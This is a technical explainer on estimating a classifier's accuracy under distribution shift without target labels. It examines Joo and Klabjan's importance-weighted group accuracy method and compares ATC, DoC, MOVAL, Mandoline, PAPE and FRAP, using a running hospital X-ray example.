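The published method uses a stricter confidence level for each interval so that all the intervals hold at once. It also adds a margin of 0.001 to every share to allow for densities that vary within a bin. To guarantee that densities hardly vary, Park and colleagues would need a number of bins that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They sort by approximate weight instead, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

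The intervals worked well in the original experiments, which had a different purpose: building sets of labels that omit the right label at most 10 percent of the time after a shift. With a single estimated weight per bin, the sets omitted it slightly too often in three of nine shifts, up to 10.7 percent of the time. With the intervals, assuming the worst case inside them, the sets omitted it at most 7.8 percent of the time, though they contained more labels.

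The worst case is too pessimistic for estimating accuracy. In the example, the lower ends of the two intervals give a target accuracy of 0.42, and the upper ends give 1.06, which is impossible. A hospital needs one value in between, so Joo and Klabjan needed a way to choose a point inside each interval.

### Two estimates of the source accuracy

The method can't check its weights directly against target accuracy, which is unknown. Instead, it tests them using the group's source accuracy, which it estimates in two ways.

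The first estimate is the share of correct predictions on the group's labelled source data, which is 0.82 in the example. It needs no weights, and only sampling noise affects it.

The second goes through the target data. Just as weights turn source results into target results, their inverses turn target results back into source results:

$$\alpha_S(G)=r\,\mathbb{E}_T\!\left[\frac{c(X)}{w(X)}\;\middle|\;G\right]$$

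Here $c(X)$ is unknown because the target images have no labels. Joo and Klabjan therefore replace it with the estimated target accuracy of the whole group, as if the model were equally accurate on every image in it. This gives

$$\hat\alpha_S^{\mathrm{IW}}(G)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_T\!\left[\frac{1}{w(X)}\;\middle|\;G\right]\cdot\hat{\mathbb{E}}_S\bigl[w(X)\,c(X)\mid G\bigr]$$

The hats mark averages over the available data. Once the weights are chosen, the right-hand side can be computed without target labels. Good weights should make the two estimates agree.

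Making this replacement means assuming that the model is equally accurate on every image in the group, which is a strong assumption. If it were true, accuracy on the target images would equal accuracy on the source images, and the weights would be unnecessary. It is false in the example, where accuracy is 0.90 on A and 0.50 on B.

### The optimisation

For each group, a standard solver looks for the weights that bring the two estimates closest together. It uses two weights for every bin $i$, $w_i^S$ for its source images and $w_i^T$ for its target images, and solves

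$$\min_{w^S,\,w^T}\Bigl(\hat\alpha_S^{\mathrm{MC}}-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_T\bigl[1/w^T\mid G\bigr]\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_S\bigl[w^S c\mid G\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

where $\hat\alpha_S^{\mathrm{MC}}$ is the first estimate. The weights must meet these conditions:

- Both weights of a bin lie inside its interval.
- The two weights of a bin are nearly equal: $(w_i^T-w_i^S)^2\le\delta_{\mathrm{tol}}$.
- The source weights have nearly the right average: $\bigl|\hat{\mathbb{E}}_S[w^S\mid G]-r\bigr|\le\delta_{\mathrm{pr}}$.
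- The inverse target weights do too: $\bigl|\hat{\mathbb{E}}_T[1/w^T\mid G]-1/r\bigr|\le\delta_{\mathrm{pr}}$.

True weights satisfy the two averaging conditions up to sampling noise. In the example, where $r$ is 1, the average weight on the source is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1, and the average inverse weight on the target is 0.4 / 0.5 + 0.6 / 3 = 1.

The true weights are the same for source and target images, but Joo and Klabjan estimate a separate set for each. A single set would appear in the objective as both $w$ and $1/w$, which makes the problem hard to solve reliably. With two sets, the problem is convex in each set when the other is fixed. After solving it, they use only the source weights in the formula for target accuracy.

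The steps above use a single temperature to adjust the target confidences before grouping. To choose it, the method tries six temperatures. It solves ten problems at each one, adds up the ten remaining squared gaps, and keeps the temperature with the smallest total. This requires solving 60 small problems per model, each with 20 unknown weights.

The reweighting formula is exact only if each group contains the same set of inputs in the source and target settings. The temperature search can violate this condition, because at any temperature other than 1, the same X-ray can belong to one group as a source image and to another as a target image. Each interval describes a bin's weight over all groups together, so if the bin mixes images with different true weights, its weight within one group can lie outside the interval.

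### The pull towards source accuracy

The objective has a less obvious property, which appears when the conditions hold exactly. Setting both tolerances to zero gives each bin a single weight and fixes the average inverse weight at $1/r$. The second estimate is then

$$\hat\alpha_S^{\mathrm{IW}}(G)=\frac{1}{r}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_S\bigl[w(X)\,c(X)\mid G\bigr]=\hat\alpha_T(G)$$

This is the estimated target accuracy. So the solver chooses weights that make the estimated target accuracy as close as possible to the source accuracy, when it is supposed to make two estimates of source accuracy agree.

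In the example, the true weights of 0.5 and 3 give a second estimate of 0.66. The first estimate is 0.82, so the objective is 0.16² = 0.0256. Weights of 1 and 1 also satisfy both averaging conditions, but they give a second estimate of 0.82 and an objective of zero, the lowest possible value. The target accuracy they give is also 0.82, which is 16 points too high.

These are the only two candidates. If $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the two bins, the conditions are $0.8a+0.2b=1$ and $0.4/a+0.6/b=1$. Substituting $b=5-4a$ into the second gives $2a^2-3a+1=0$, whose solutions are $a=0.5$ and $a=1$. The objective always favours the wrong solution, $a=b=1$. Only the intervals rule it out, because they require a weight of at most 0.71 for A and at least 1.7 for B.

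With only 20 source and 20 target images in the same proportions, the intervals would run from 0.20 to 1.14 for A and from 0.83 to 14 for B. Both intervals include 1, so the solver would choose 0.82.

In any group, not only the one in the example, giving all images the same weight $r$ satisfies the averaging conditions exactly, makes the objective zero, and sets the target accuracy equal to the source accuracy. With ten bins there are usually many other solutions, and the objective favours those whose target accuracy is closest to the source accuracy. At this limit, the temperature search likewise keeps the temperature at which the estimated target accuracies differ least from the source accuracies.

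Joo and Klabjan set $\delta_{\mathrm{tol}}$ to 0.1 and $\delta_{\mathrm{pr}}$ to 0.3 in the published runs, so those runs are not at this limit. A bin's two weights can therefore differ by about 0.32, and in a group with $r=1$ the average inverse weight can lie between 0.7 and 1.3. The second estimate can then differ from the estimated target accuracy by up to 30 percent. This weakens the pull but allows many more solutions. In the example, with the intervals in the table, the solver can bring the objective to zero with any target accuracy from about 0.63 to 0.88, including the correct answer of 0.66. The solution it returns depends on where it starts and how it searches.

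Bias towards source accuracy does little harm if the predictions in a group have similar accuracy. Suppose accuracy in the example were 0.84 on A and 0.80 on B. The source accuracy would be 0.832 and the target accuracy 0.816, so even the worst solution would be off by less than two points. The method therefore depends heavily on confidence groups being uniform in this way, and the grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues found after a shift could make its estimates inaccurate.

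### The error bound

Joo and Klabjan justify the objective by first bounding the error in source accuracy, then arguing that a small error there implies a small error in target accuracy.

Their Proposition 3.1 covers the first step. It compares the true source accuracy with the one obtained by taking the actual results on the target images, right or wrong, and weighting them back to the source with the fitted weights. With high probability, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

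$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}+\frac{r}{2}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_T\bigl[(c(X)-\hat\alpha_T)^2\mid G\bigr]+\frac{1}{w_{\min}^2}\Bigr)$$

The term $\epsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is what remains of the objective after optimisation. The proposition defines it as the squared gap between the two estimates, but the proof requires the unsquared gap. Since the gap is usually below 1, squaring makes it smaller, so the printed bound is too tight. For the true weights in the example, the term should be 0.16 instead of 0.0256.

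The second term, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}$, is sampling noise. It shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled source predictions in the group, so quadrupling that number halves it.

The last term accounts for the error from treating all images in the group as equally easy. It depends on the spread of right and wrong predictions around the estimated accuracy, which is smaller in a uniform group, and on the smallest fitted weight, $w_{\min}$. This term is so large that the bound guarantees almost nothing. For the true weights in the example it equals (0.224 + 4) / 2 = 2.11, although an accuracy can't be wrong by more than 1. For the wrong weights of 1 and 1 it is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625, which makes the total lower than for the true weights. In any group that is equally common in both settings, the smallest weight is at most 1, so this term alone is at least 0.5.

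The proposition also assumes that both tolerances are zero. In that limit, a small objective means only that the estimated target accuracy is close to the source accuracy.

For the second step, the paper states without proof that the error in target accuracy is at most the error in source accuracy times the largest weight times $r^2$. This bound can fail when the errors in different weights cancel. For example, with weights of 0.9 for A and 5/7 for B, weighting the actual target results back to the source gives 0.36 / 0.9 + 0.30 / (5/7) = 0.82, so the source error is zero. But the estimated target accuracy is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 5/7 = 0.72, which is 6 points too high. These weights meet the averaging conditions with the published tolerance, and again only the intervals exclude them.

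Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that a loose bound could make the method much less effective, and they rely on experiments to show that it works anyway.

### What the experiments found

To test both steps, Joo and Klabjan collected 720 sets of fitted weights from OfficeHome, one for each combination of twelve transfers, ten groups and six temperatures. They used the target labels to measure how wrong each set was. Errors in source accuracy and errors in target accuracy were closely correlated, at 0.8. So although the inequality between them can fail, it seems to have been a fair guide on this data.

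But a hospital can't use that correlation, because computing the error in source accuracy requires knowing which target predictions were right. It can compute only the objective, which was more weakly linked to the error in target accuracy. Joo and Klabjan attribute the weaker link to the two loose inequalities between the objective and that error. They also report that solutions with the same objective, including several with an objective of zero, had very different errors in target accuracy. They call this a non-identifiability issue, and the two-bin example shows how it can arise. They suggest looking for an objective that distinguishes such solutions.

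They also removed parts of the method to see which ones matter. The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, on the four OfficeHome transfers used to compare grouping rules in the previous section. "Wide intervals" means every weight could be anywhere between 1/6 and 6, regardless of the counts. "Midpoints" means each weight was set to the middle of its interval, with no optimisation.

| Transfer | Full method | Wide intervals | Midpoints |
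|---|---|---|---|
| Art to product | 4.70 | 11.00 | 31.62 |
| Product to clip art | 17.49 | 29.73 | 30.35 |
| Real-world to clip art | 9.52 | 24.44 | 26.32 |
| Real-world to product | 8.14 | 2.09 | 10.60 |
| Average | 9.97 | 16.82 | 24.70 |

Without the intervals from the counts, the average error rises by nearly 7 points. This fits the example, where only those intervals kept the solver away from the source accuracy. The exception is the transfer from real-world photographs to product pictures, where the wide intervals did much better. The model's own confidence was also least wrong on this transfer, so the source accuracies may have been nearly right for the target.

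The midpoints did worse still. With two other training methods, their average ECE was higher than that of the model's uncorrected confidence (26.17 against 22.44, and 32.73 against 27.54). In most groups, the true accuracy did lie between the values implied by the interval's lower and upper ends. But it tended to be near the lower end in groups with low confidence and near the middle in groups with high confidence, so no fixed position would have suited every group.

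The optimisation clearly helps, but the objective may not be the reason. The midpoint version also drops the averaging conditions, which could explain much of the difference. An interval for a ratio stretches further upwards than downwards, so its midpoint is usually too high. In the example, the midpoints are 0.53 and 3.6, which give a target accuracy of 0.74 instead of 0.66. Their average over the source images is 1.14, when it should be 1. Dividing both weights by 1.14 brings the estimate down to 0.65, one point from the truth, without using the objective. Joo and Klabjan did not report a version that keeps the averaging conditions and drops the objective, which would show how much the objective contributes.

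## Estimating group accuracy from confidence, classes and slices

Importance weights are hard to estimate for images because each image has so many pixel values. A model's confidence is only one number per prediction, and it usually drops when the inputs get harder. Several methods estimate accuracy from that drop without using importance weights.

### Counting predictions below a threshold

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, comes from the 2022 paper in which Garg and colleagues proved that no method works for every shift. It takes three steps:

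1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source data held out from training.
2. Set a threshold so that the share of source predictions with lower confidence equals the share that are wrong.
3. Take the share of target predictions above the threshold as the estimated target accuracy.

Suppose the source accuracy is 0.80. A fifth of the predictions are wrong, so the threshold is the 20th percentile of source confidence, say 0.62. If 35 percent of the target predictions have confidence below 0.62, the estimated target accuracy is 0.65.

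Some predictions below the threshold are correct, and some above it are wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 source predictions, 200 are wrong and 200 fall below the threshold, but only 110 do both. Then 90 correct predictions fall below the threshold and 90 wrong ones fall above it, so they cancel out in the accuracy estimate. ATC assumes that these two counts are also equal on the target data. If 150 of 1,000 target predictions are wrong but above the threshold, and only 100 are correct but below it, the estimate is 5 percentage points too high.

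Garg and colleagues proved that the balance holds in a simple artificial case where one input feature always points to the right class, with varying strength, and another usually does but can point to the wrong one. If the unreliable feature points to the wrong class more often on the target data, accuracy falls and ATC's estimate falls by the same amount. If the reliable feature covers a narrower range of values on the target data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

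An older method, difference of confidences or DoC, uses the average confidence instead of a threshold. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence is too optimistic as an estimate of accuracy, but that its change from one dataset to another is a useful guide to the change in accuracy. With $\bar q_S$ and $\bar q_T$ for the average confidence on source and target data, and $\alpha_S$ for the source accuracy, the estimate is

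$$\hat\alpha_T=\alpha_S+(\bar q_T-\bar q_S)$$

If source accuracy is 0.80 and average confidence falls from 0.90 on the source data to 0.82 on the target data, the difference of confidences (DoC) method estimates target accuracy as 0.72. This assumes that the model is overconfident by the same 10 points on both datasets. Models often become more overconfident after a shift, in which case DoC underestimates the loss of accuracy.

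Garg and colleagues compared the methods on images, after temperature scaling on source data. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points. Living-17 is a set of animal pictures in 17 classes.

| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, newly collected images | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) with artificial noise, blur and similar | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
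| Living-17, same kinds of animal as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal in each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

DoC is hardly better than average confidence here because temperature scaling has already removed most of the overconfidence on the source. ATC is far more accurate, but it is still off by more than 14 points when the classes contain unfamiliar animals. Another version of DoC, also from Guillory and colleagues, uses labels from other shifted datasets to learn how much accuracy changes with confidence. When Garg and colleagues fitted it on the familiar animals, its error on the new ones fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points. In that comparison, ATC had an error of 10.2 points without using any such labels.

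A hospital can apply ATC to one group at a time. For bedridden patients, it would set the threshold on that group's source X-rays and count the group's target X-rays above it. But a single overall threshold is useless for groups defined by confidence, because almost every such group lies entirely above or below it and so gets an estimated accuracy of 1 or 0. The hospital can still correct the model's confidence by using the overall estimate to rescale the source accuracies of the confidence groups.

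### One threshold per class

A single confidence threshold also gives poor accuracy estimates for rare classes, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) showed in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*. A model trained on few pneumonia images tends to mistake pneumonia images for normal ones and rarely does the reverse. When it predicts pneumonia, it is usually right, but its confidence is low. An invented example with 1,000 source predictions illustrates the problem.

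| Predicted class | Predictions | True accuracy | Below the threshold | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 800 | 0.775 | 120 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 200 | 0.90 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.80 |

The two errors cancel in the total. If the model predicts the two classes equally often on the target data, and its accuracy and confidence within each class stay the same, true accuracy rises to 0.8375 while the estimate falls to 0.725.

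The remedy is to fit a separate parameter for each predicted class. MOVAL, a tool that Li and colleagues based on their 2022 study, does this for temperature scaling, DoC and ATC. For the $N_j$ source predictions of class $j$, $q_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, $q_i(T)$ is its confidence at temperature $T$, and $\alpha_j$ is the share of the $N_j$ predictions that are correct.

- **Temperature scaling:** choose the temperature $T_j$ that minimises $\bigl|\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i q_i(T_j)-\alpha_j\bigr|$.
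- **DoC:** subtract $d_j=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i q_i-\alpha_j$ from every confidence in the class.
- **ATC:** choose the threshold $t_j$ that minimises $\bigl|\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[q_i>t_j]-\alpha_j\bigr|$, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the ATC threshold would be the 10th percentile of confidence among pneumonia predictions for pneumonia, and the 22.5th percentile among normal predictions for normal images. The estimate of target accuracy would then be 0.8375, which is correct.

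The researchers tested MOVAL on six tasks with 6,572 test settings in all. Three tasks involve outlining organs or lesions in MRI scans. The other three are classification tasks, two using collections of small photographs and one using a collection of skin lesions in seven classes. Each photograph collection has 100 times as many training images in the most common class as in the rarest. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates on the classification tasks, in percentage points.

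| Method | One parameter for all classes | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 4.45 | 2.93 |

Of the 197 shifts behind these averages, 190 are artificial corruptions of the small photographs. The other seven are skin lesion collections from other institutions, which are closer to the hospital's situation. On those seven, class-specific thresholds reduced ATC's error from 8.3 to 6.0 points, or from 6.9 to 4.7 with temperature scaling first. The 2022 study used six such collections, and the improvement from 7.1 to 5.8 points was not statistically significant.

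Temperature scaling before ATC would not help the hospital with two classes. With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change how the predictions rank by confidence, so the same ones fall below the threshold.

Class-specific parameters are especially useful when rare classes become more common, but they may not be enough. When Li and colleagues kept only the two rarest classes of the ten-class photographs in the target data, these parameters reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still very large. This is partly because accuracy within a predicted class depends on how common the classes are. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of pneumonia cases and classifies 95 percent of normal images correctly. If 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, its "normal" predictions are right 98 percent of the time. If half have it, they are right 83 percent of the time. A threshold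 fitted at the old frequency captures this drop only to the extent that the model's confidence also falls.

The hospital may also want to know the model's sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases it detects. This is accuracy within a true class, which can't be measured directly without labels, so MOVAL estimates it from the corrected probabilities. Suppose 100 pneumonia predictions each have a 0.80 probability of pneumonia, and 900 normal predictions each have a 0.02 probability. The model is then expected to detect 80 cases and miss 18, so the estimated sensitivity is 80/98, or 0.82. MOVAL's sensitivity estimates were much less accurate than its estimates of overall accuracy. Their average error on the classification tasks was 15.0 points with class-specific parameters and 20.4 without.

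### Rare classes and conditions of use

Each class needs enough labelled source examples. About 60 validation samples were enough for stable results on the ten-class photographs, though the paper gives this figure per class in its practical advice and per case in its results section. Even with 60 predictions in a class, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about 5 points.

For rarer classes, MOVAL can share one parameter among several classes that the model predicts about equally often. For a batch $b$ of classes, it minimises

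$$\Bigl|\sum_{j\in b}N_j\,(\alpha'_j-\alpha_j)\Bigr|$$

where $\alpha'_j$ is the estimated accuracy of class $j$. Three classes with 20 predictions each would have 60 between them. But only the batch total has to match, so the estimate can still be too high for one class and too low for another.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are made, such as a new scanner or protocol. They advise users to check three conditions, while acknowledging that users can't always meet them all:

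- The labels mean the same thing in both settings.
- The patients come from similar regions and demographic groups, with similar patterns of disease.
- The classes are, ideally, about equally common in both settings.

The hospital with many more bedridden patients would probably violate the second condition. The researchers recommend manual review or some extra labels if the estimated performance is too low for the application, different confidence measures disagree, or the estimated class frequencies are far from those in the validation data.

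### Using what people know about the shift

A confidence-based method can't detect a loss of accuracy that leaves the model's confidence unchanged. But the people using the model often know what has changed. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) lets them express this knowledge as slicing functions, simple rules that return yes or no for each input. A hospital's rules could check whether the patient was lying in bed or whether the image is blurred. The outputs may be noisy, and the slices may overlap. Mandoline then computes importance weights from these outputs instead of from the raw inputs.

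In one test, a model classified photographs of faces as male or female. Blurry images made up 1 percent of the source data and 30 percent of the target data, so a blurry image gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30 and a sharp image gets 0.70/0.99 = 0.71. One type of model was right on 97.5 percent of the sharp images and 91 percent of the blurry ones. Its weighted accuracy is therefore 0.70 × 97.5 + 0.30 × 91 = 95.6 percent, which matches its true target accuracy. Over all the runs with this type of model, the estimates were off by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.53 when the weights came from a classifier trained on image features and 1.74 without weights.

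Using slices avoids the loss of precision caused by irrelevant differences, such as the difference in brightness that reduced the effective sample size in the previous section. It can also help when the raw inputs don't overlap at all. If every target X-ray has a new scanner's stamp in the corner and no source X-ray does, weights computed from the whole image are useless, but the answers to a slice question such as "Was the patient lying in bed?" still overlap.

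Ten slicing functions give 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many to estimate reliably how often each one occurs. Mandoline therefore models the logarithm of the weight as a sum, with one term for each answer and one for each pair of functions that the user marks as related. It fits these terms so that the weighted source data have the same share of "yes" answers as the target data. Users can also state how reliable each function is, for example that 90 percent of the images it flags as blurred really are blurred, and the method accounts for those errors.

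Rough functions can be good enough to estimate accuracy. To detect mentions of men in online comments, the researchers searched for words such as "man" and "male", and they used similar rules for seven other identities. The resulting accuracy estimate for a model that detects toxic comments was off by 0.10 points, compared with 1.62 without weights. In the main comparison on the same data, however, ordinary classifier weights had a smaller error of 0.03.

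Leaving out an important slice can cause large errors. In another experiment, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In every target pair, the second sentence used only words from the first, and it followed in half of the cases. Such pairs were less common in the main source collection, where the second sentence followed in 98.3 percent of them. With a single slice for shared words, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 16.9 points, because the slice contained the right pairs but the mix of labels within it had changed. Slices for signs of contradiction, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. Adding the output of a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart reduced it to 0.6.

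If nobody knows what has changed, users can base the weights on slices by predicted class and the model's uncertainty. When Chen and colleagues did this for eight language models moved to a more varied collection of text, the accuracy estimates were off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 6.2 without weights. This approach works less well on images. Garg and colleagues tried weights based only on confidence, and the error on newly collected ImageNet images was 6.5 points, about three times that of ATC. Such weights are correct only if accuracy at each level of confidence stays the same, but it often changes after a shift.

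### Weighted recalibration for tables

Importance weights are easier to estimate for a table with few columns than for images. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, combine such weights with the model's scores in a method called PAPE, for classifiers with two classes:

1. Estimate importance weights with a second classifier, as in the previous section.
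2. Fit a weighted regression on the source rows that predicts the label from the model's score.
3. Apply the regression to the scores of the target rows. This gives each prediction an estimated chance of being correct, and the average is the estimated accuracy.

In the previous section's example with image kinds A and B, plain weighting gave an accuracy of 0.66. PAPE would give the same estimate if the model had assigned every image the same score. The methods differ when scores vary. Plain weighting averages right-or-wrong outcomes over source rows, while PAPE averages probabilities over target rows, which tends to reduce the noise. The error of PAPE's accuracy estimate is provably at most the average calibration error of the new probabilities on the target data.

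They tested it on US census data, with five prediction tasks, 50 states and five types of model. After they removed small datasets and models that did worse than chance, 959 combinations remained. They trained the models on data from 2015, used labelled data from 2016 as the source, and estimated accuracy on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average error in units of the random variation in a batch's accuracy, which is about 0.9 percentage points for a model that is right 80 percent of the time.

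| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| Recalibration without weights | 1.08 |
| DoC, fitted on resampled source data | 1.13 |
| ATC | 1.58 |
| Source accuracy, unchanged | 1.62 |

Random variation alone would cause an average error of about 0.8, so PAPE had little left to improve. Its lead over plain weighting was small. ATC, which was clearly best in Garg and colleagues' tests on images, was barely better here than assuming nothing had changed.

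PAPE assumes covariate shift, although concept shift is a particular risk with tabular data. The tests followed each state over only two years, and a move between states could involve concept shift, as in the earlier example of Nebraska and Louisiana. PAPE can score any group by averaging over its members, but the regression uses only the score, so two groups with the same scores and different accuracies get the same estimate unless the hospital fits a separate regression for each.

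### A foundation model as a second source of evidence

A model that makes confident mistakes can mislead any method that relies on its confidence alone. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, propose checking it against a foundation model, which has been trained on very large and varied data. Their method, FRAP, uses CLIP, the general image model among the hospital's six candidates, or a similar model called SigLIP. CLIP can classify images without extra training by comparing each image with the names of the classes. FRAP works as follows:

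1. Rescale CLIP's raw scores, which give almost equal probabilities to all classes. The temperature is the one that brings CLIP's probabilities closest to the main model's on the target images.
2. Mix the two models' probabilities, weighting each model by its confidence.
3. Multiply the main model's probability for each class by the mixed probability for that class, and add up the results.
4. Set a threshold for this sum on the source data and count target predictions above it, as in ATC.

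Suppose the main model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. If CLIP gives it 0.7, the mixed probability is 0.81 and the sum is 0.75. If CLIP gives it 0.3, the mixed probability is 0.64 and the sum is 0.61. With a threshold of 0.7, FRAP counts the prediction as correct in the first case and wrong in the second. ATC treats both cases the same because the main model's confidence is 0.9 in each.

Over 18 test sets, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP, compared with 8.5 for ATC. The closest competing method had an average error of 6.7 points. It uses optimal transport to compare the model's predictions with the source labels, and needs no second model. FRAP was the best method on 6 of the 18 sets. On handwritten digits, its error with CLIP was 12.4 points, while averaging the model's confidence gave an error of 2.0.

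When the researchers replaced the foundation model with random probabilities, the average error rose to 8.1, still slightly below ATC's. So most, but not all, of FRAP's advantage over ATC comes from the foundation model. None of the test sets were medical. CLIP may be poor at reading X-rays, and even a good medical model would not help with mistakes it shares with the model being evaluated.

### Comparing the methods

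All of these methods use labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. The table shows what else each method needs, which groups it can estimate accuracy for, and what it assumes about the shift.

| Method | Also needs | Groups it can score | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Nothing | Predicted classes and recorded attributes | The balance between correct predictions below the threshold and wrong ones above it |
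| DoC | Nothing | Any, but it returns roughly the source accuracy for a narrow confidence group | The gap between confidence and accuracy |
| MOVAL | Tens of labelled source examples per class | Predicted classes | The patient population, the meaning of the labels and, ideally, the class frequencies |
| Mandoline | Slicing functions that capture the shift | Any group with enough labelled source examples | Accuracy among inputs with the same true answers to the slicing questions |
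| PAPE | Inputs with few variables | Any, preferably with a separate regression for each | The chance of each label given an input |
| FRAP | A foundation model that is good at the task | Predicted classes and recorded attributes | The same balance as for ATC, using the combined score |

Fewer methods are suitable for groups based on confidence, such as the ten that Joo and Klabjan use. ATC estimates an accuracy of 0 or 1 for most of these groups, and DoC's estimates are close to their source accuracy. Mandoline and PAPE can detect when accuracy changes at a given confidence level, but both depend on importance weights. None of the experiments described here compared these methods with Joo and Klabjan's on such groups.

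## Choosing between candidate models

Developers who train their own classifier usually have many versions to choose from. They save copies, or checkpoints, at intervals during training. They also repeat the training with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed in advance, such as how strongly to push source and target images towards similar features. Joo and Klabjan use one procedure for all such candidates, and it works equally well for ready-made models:

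1. Set aside some target inputs that no candidate saw in training.
2. For each candidate, form groups and estimate each group's accuracy on the target data.
3. Give every held-out target input the estimate for its group, and average over the inputs.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose the developers retrain model B from the first section, and the new version is better on standing patients and worse on bedridden ones. The hospital now has three candidates. As before, the shares of standing, sitting and bedridden patients are 60, 30 and 10 percent in the source data and 30, 30 and 40 percent in the target data.

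| Candidate | Standing | Sitting | Lying in bed | Source average | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.860 | 0.725 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Model B, retrained | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.852 | 0.777 |

Model A scores higher than the retrained model B on the source data (0.860 versus 0.852) but lower on the target data (0.725 versus 0.777). Ranking all three candidates by their source averages gives the reverse of their order on the target data.

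### Only the order matters

The hospital can pick the best candidate from inaccurate estimates as long as they put the models in the right order. If every estimate is 5 points too high, the target averages become 0.775, 0.834 and 0.827, and model B still wins. Errors that differ between candidates are more harmful because they can change the order. If the estimate for model A is 4 points too high and the other two are 2 points too low, model A comes first with 0.765 against 0.764 for model B. The hospital then chooses model A and loses almost 6 points of accuracy.

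Accuracy estimates for the candidates share more of their error when all the candidates are scored on the same images. Suppose two models are each right on about 80 percent of 1,000 labelled images. If the hospital tests them on separate sets of images, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If it tests them on the same images, and one model is right and the other wrong on only 5 percent of them, the standard error is 0.7 points.

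A wrong estimate of the patient mix may not matter either. If 30 percent of the target patients are sitting, model B beats model A whenever more than about 18 percent are bedridden, so the hospital could be far off the true 40 percent and still choose correctly. There is less room for error in choosing between the two versions of model B, because that choice changes at 30 percent bedridden. The best model can therefore differ from one set of patients to the next. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) treats model selection as a choice for a single unlabelled batch when the class frequencies change.

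Joo and Klabjan's method, IW-GAE, does not fully benefit from shared errors because it estimates importance weights from each candidate's own features, so the weights and their errors differ between candidates. Strongly adapted features are similar for source and target images, which gives weights close to 1, while features with little adaptation can give extreme weights for the same images.

However, the pull towards source accuracy described earlier may harm model selection less than it harms confidence. If the weights corrected nothing, each group would get its source accuracy, and a candidate's score would be the average of these over the target images. That score would still fall when more target predictions landed in low-confidence groups, so it can rank candidates reasonably well. Joo and Klabjan did not compare their method with this simpler score, which would have shown how much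 the weights add.

### The average or the worst group

At a hospital with the source mix of patients, model A has the highest average accuracy even though it is wrong on half of the bedridden patients. If we instead chose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group, we would pick model B, which is 2.2 points less accurate on average but 20 points more accurate on bedridden patients.

Worst-group accuracy is the better criterion when mistakes in a small group are especially harmful or the mix of patients is likely to change. If the group accuracies stay the same, model B's overall accuracy cannot fall below 0.70 for any mix of these patients, whereas model A's could fall to 0.50.

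This only makes sense for groups based on recorded attributes, because even a very good model is often wrong in its low-confidence group.

The lowest estimate is also likely to be too low by chance. If ten groups all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and the hospital has 50 labelled images for each, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies is typically around 0.71. Merging very small groups before comparing the candidates reduces this problem.

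### Criteria that use source labels

The simplest alternative to group estimates is source validation, which picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. It works when the candidates that are more accurate on source data are also more accurate on target data. According to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), researchers have found a close linear relationship between source and target accuracy in some cases, and no correlation or a negative one in others.

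Importance-weighted validation, the method of Sugiyama and colleagues, needs no groups, but a few heavily weighted images can dominate the result.

Deep embedded validation, or DEV, tries to reduce this noise. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the weights from the network's features and then correct the weighted error. The correction uses the fact that true weights average 1 over the source data. If the average in a sample is higher, the sample probably contains too many heavily weighted images. With $W$ for the weights and $L$ for the weighted losses, the score is

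$$\mathrm{DEV}=\bar L-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}\,(\bar W-1)$$

and the candidate with the lowest score wins.

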